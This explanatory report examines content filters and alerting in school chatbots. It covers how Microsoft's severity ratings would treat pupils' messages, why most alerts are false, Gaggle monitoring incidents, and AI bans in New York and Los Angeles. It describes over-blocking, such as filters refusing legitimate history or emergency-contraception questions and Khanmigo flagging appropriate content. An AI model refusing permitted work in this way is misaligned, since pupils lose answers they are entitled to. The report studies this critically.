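GDS wrote its own rules for GOV.UK Chat's output check, but a school using the standard filter relies on Microsoft's definitions of each severity level. The table shows the ratings those definitions imply for four messages, though the software may rate a message differently.

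| Pupil's message | Likely rating | Low threshold | Medium threshold (default) | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How many people died in the Rwandan genocide?" | Violence, medium | Blocked | Blocked | Answered |
| "How does the contraceptive pill work?" | Sexual, safe | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| "My dad hits me when he's drunk." | Violence, low | Blocked | Answered | Answered |
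| "My uncle sexually abused me." | Sexual, high | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Microsoft rates historical references to genocide as medium severity, even when they don't endorse it. The same Microsoft page lists history and education among the safe contexts for violent terms, so a student's question about genocide might pass. If it doesn't, loosening only the threshold for questions won't help, because the answer will also mention genocide and the output filter may block it.

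A personal experience of violence is rated only low. The genocide question therefore rates higher than the disclosure about the father, so any threshold that blocks the disclosure also blocks the history question. Setting a different threshold for each category doesn't solve this, since both messages fall under violence. Raising the violence threshold to "high" would let through the history question, but also requests for instructions on hurting somebody, which Microsoft rates as medium.

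The contraception question passes at every setting because it is educational. But if a 15-year-old asks the more urgent question of whether they need emergency contraception after having sex, the filter might block it at every setting, because Microsoft's definition of high severity includes potential references to underage sex.

Blocking is also an odd response to a disclosure of abuse, because the pupil receives a refusal. Letting the message through is little better if the school's alerts are sent only when the filter blocks something, because no adult learns of the disclosure. Microsoft's example of a low rating for self-harm is a message asking for advice about thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide. The filter would not block that message at the default threshold.

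A school could set different thresholds for blocking messages and alerting staff. The filter also rates messages it doesn't block, so the school could block those rated medium or higher but alert staff to any rated low or higher. The chatbot could then respond to a pupil who writes that their father hits them and suggest where to get help, while a member of staff received an alert. However, a low rating for violence also covers short stories with fights in them, and staff would have to check those too.

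Microsoft trained and tested the models for these four categories in eight languages, including English, Chinese and Spanish, and warns that accuracy may vary in others. A pupil who writes in Arabic about trouble at home may therefore get less protection than one who writes in English.

### Most alerts can be false even if the filter is good

Suppose pupils send 10,000 messages, of which 50 are worrying. A filter that catches 90 percent of those finds 45 and misses 5. If it also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,950, it raises 199 false alerts. Staff then receive 244 alerts, of which only 45, or 18 percent, concern worrying messages.

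Such a filter is right about 98 percent of the time, but most of its alerts are wrong, because harmless messages outnumber worrying ones by 199 to 1. If *p* is the share of messages that are worrying, *s* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| Worrying messages in 10,000 | Harmless messages wrongly flagged | Alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
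|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 244 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 95 | 47% |
| 5 | 2% | 204 | 2% |

If each alert took five minutes to review, staff would spend about 20 hours on 244 alerts, including nearly 17 hours on false alarms. The bigger problem may be that a teacher who has opened 20 alerts about swear words and stories reads the next one less carefully.

A second check can reduce the number of false alerts. If it removed 80 percent of them and kept 95 percent of the real ones, staff would receive about 83 alerts, 43 of them real. But the two checks together would miss 7 worrying messages instead of 5. Khan Academy adds human review to its automatic system, though it doesn't make clear whether the review happens before a teacher receives the alert.

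### What false alarm rates schools have recorded

The best published figures on alerts come from software that monitors far more than chatbots. Gaggle, an American company, scans what pupils write and store on school accounts, including emails, documents and photos. In the Associated Press article *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) reported that Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues.

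So a little over a third of the alerts concerned something real, about twice the share in the example. With 50 worrying messages in 10,000, the filter would have to wrongly flag about 0.9 percent of harmless messages to match that share. However, the officials may have counted some real but minor problems as nonissues, and nobody knows how many worrying messages Gaggle missed.

More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. Gaggle also flagged pupils in a photography class for nudity and deleted their pictures, but copies the pupils had kept showed this was a mistake. Another pupil said she was flagged for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The district later adjusted the settings. A school chatbot may be more prone to these mistakes because most of what pupils type into it is homework.

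Even a low false alarm rate can affect many pupils over a year. If a pupil sends 200 harmless messages and the filter wrongly flags one in 1,000, the pupil has an 18 percent chance of at least one false alert. Between October 2023 and October 2024, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, or about 10 percent of the district, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an Associated Press investigation in Value the Markets. At the district's arts school, alerts involved about one in four pupils, perhaps because pupils there write more fiction. One pupil at the school had to see the principal after writing a story with a mildly violent scene.

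There appear to be no public independent tests of whether the filters in EdChat, NSWEduChat or Khanmigo block appropriate content or miss harmful content. Khan Academy acknowledges that Khanmigo sometimes flags appropriate content because the system prioritizes safety. ChatGPT Health's unreliable crisis banner is a different safeguard, but it shows that missed harm can also be a serious problem.

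Schools can't easily measure how many worrying messages a filter misses by reading a sample of unflagged ones. In the example, the filter lets 9,756 messages through and 5 of them are worrying, so a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 42 percent chance of including any of the 5. An education department could instead write several hundred test messages, including disclosures with slang and spelling mistakes, and count how many the filter catches. It could measure over-blocking with real questions from history, biology and health lessons. Both tests would be cheap compared with building a chatbot, and the department could repeat them after each change of model.

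### Privacy and the duty of care

Current and former pupils have sued the Lawrence district over Gaggle, software that checks pupils' writing for dangerous words. The Lawrence Journal-World reports that the lawsuit accuses the district of searching all pupils' expression "without any suspicion" of wrongdoing. Pupils may also write less freely if they know the software is checking their work, and some of the plaintiffs were student journalists.

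Monitoring also creates records that can leak. According to Newsday, reporters investigating school surveillance requested records and accidentally received almost 3,500 sensitive pupil documents. The documents had no password protection, so anyone with the link could read them. A chatbot's logs may be just as sensitive if pupils confide in the chatbot.

False alarms can also do direct harm. Lurye describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee who made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a school chat, after friends had teased her about her complexion. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says that police strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment". In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 cases in which the authorities sent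 a pupil to hospital for an involuntary mental health assessment. Some of those pupils may have needed it urgently, but the numbers don't show how many.

Schools reply that they have a duty to protect pupils and can't ignore a warning they could have seen. Officials in Lawrence say the technology has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A counsellor in Vancouver said that even a false alarm gives her a chance to meet a pupil she might not otherwise know. This argument is much less persuasive when a police officer, rather than a counsellor, makes the first contact. Lawrence has since stopped using Gaggle, but Smith, in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*, reports that the district switched to another company's software that monitors the same kinds of files and accounts.

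The duty of care is a good argument for alerts about suicide or abuse, but not for telling six teachers that a pupil swore. New South Wales's privacy notice mentions alerts only for self-harm. This is less intrusive than Khanmigo's long list, but it leaves out disclosures of abuse.

Which adult receives the alert matters most when the danger is at home. If a child got Khanmigo through a parent and writes that this parent hits them, the alert goes to that parent. With a school account, the parent is not alerted directly, but a parent connected to the account can still find the flagged message in the chat history. Writing the message might then put the child in more danger. Khan Academy could send messages about abuse to a trained person outside the family and hide them from the parent, but it would have to recognise such messages reliably.

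### Bans in New York City and Los Angeles

A district can avoid filter errors by not offering pupils a chatbot. New York City's moratorium for the 2026–27 school year covers preschool to eighth grade, when pupils are about 14. It affects nearly 600,000 pupils, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city also bars companion chatbots in every grade. Up to 50,000 high school pupils may use one of five approved tools under the direct supervision of a trained teacher. Most of the tools have weekly time limits, such as 15 minutes for an English program and 20 for a maths program.

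New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* makes exceptions for assistive technology for pupils with disabilities and for necessary tools for pupils learning English. It also bars staff from using AI to monitor behaviour and reserves crisis support for qualified people. The city therefore relies on teachers and counsellors, rather than automatic alerts, to notice a pupil in trouble.

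Los Angeles barred all of its estimated 378,000 pupils from using generative AI for a year. Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, reports that software now blocks all such tools on the district's laptops and tablets. Previously, pupils aged 13 or over could use approved tools after completing lessons in digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive. The district says it is using the year to review safeguards and the use of AI in teaching.

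Mills Rodrigo (2026) notes in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that both districts previously blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, but New York had reversed its decision by May and Los Angeles was considering looser rules by August. Parents and teachers are better organised now, and a campaign by some of them led New York to drop a more permissive draft policy this year.

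Enforcing a ban has also become harder. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, points out that companies are building generative AI into many digital tools, so blocking a list of chatbots is no longer enough. Michael Mulgrew, the head of New York's teachers' union, argued that the city should demand safeguards from its vendors rather than leave schools to work out afterwards which products break the rule (ABC News, *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students*, 2026).

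The Australian policies have something in common with these bans. New South Wales also blocks other AI tools for pupils on its networks unless the department has approved them, but it gives pupils its own chatbot. It acknowledges that its restrictions don't reduce the risks from AI tools outside school, and the restrictions in New York and Los Angeles have the same limit. A pupil with a phone can still ask ChatGPT for an essay or tell it about problems at home.

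In the earlier example, a ban would prevent the 199 false alerts but also the 45 real ones. It helps the pupils who would have written those 45 messages if they talk to a teacher instead, but if they write to a general chatbot at night, the school won't know. A ban may still make sense for young children, who have more to lose from skipping basic practice and are less likely to have a phone. The choice is harder for teenagers, many of whom already use chatbots at home.

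New York has asked a group of pupils, parents, educators and experts to study the moratorium and recommend a policy by April 2027. The moratorium began in every elementary and middle school at once, so the group will have no similar schools in the city outside the moratorium for comparison.
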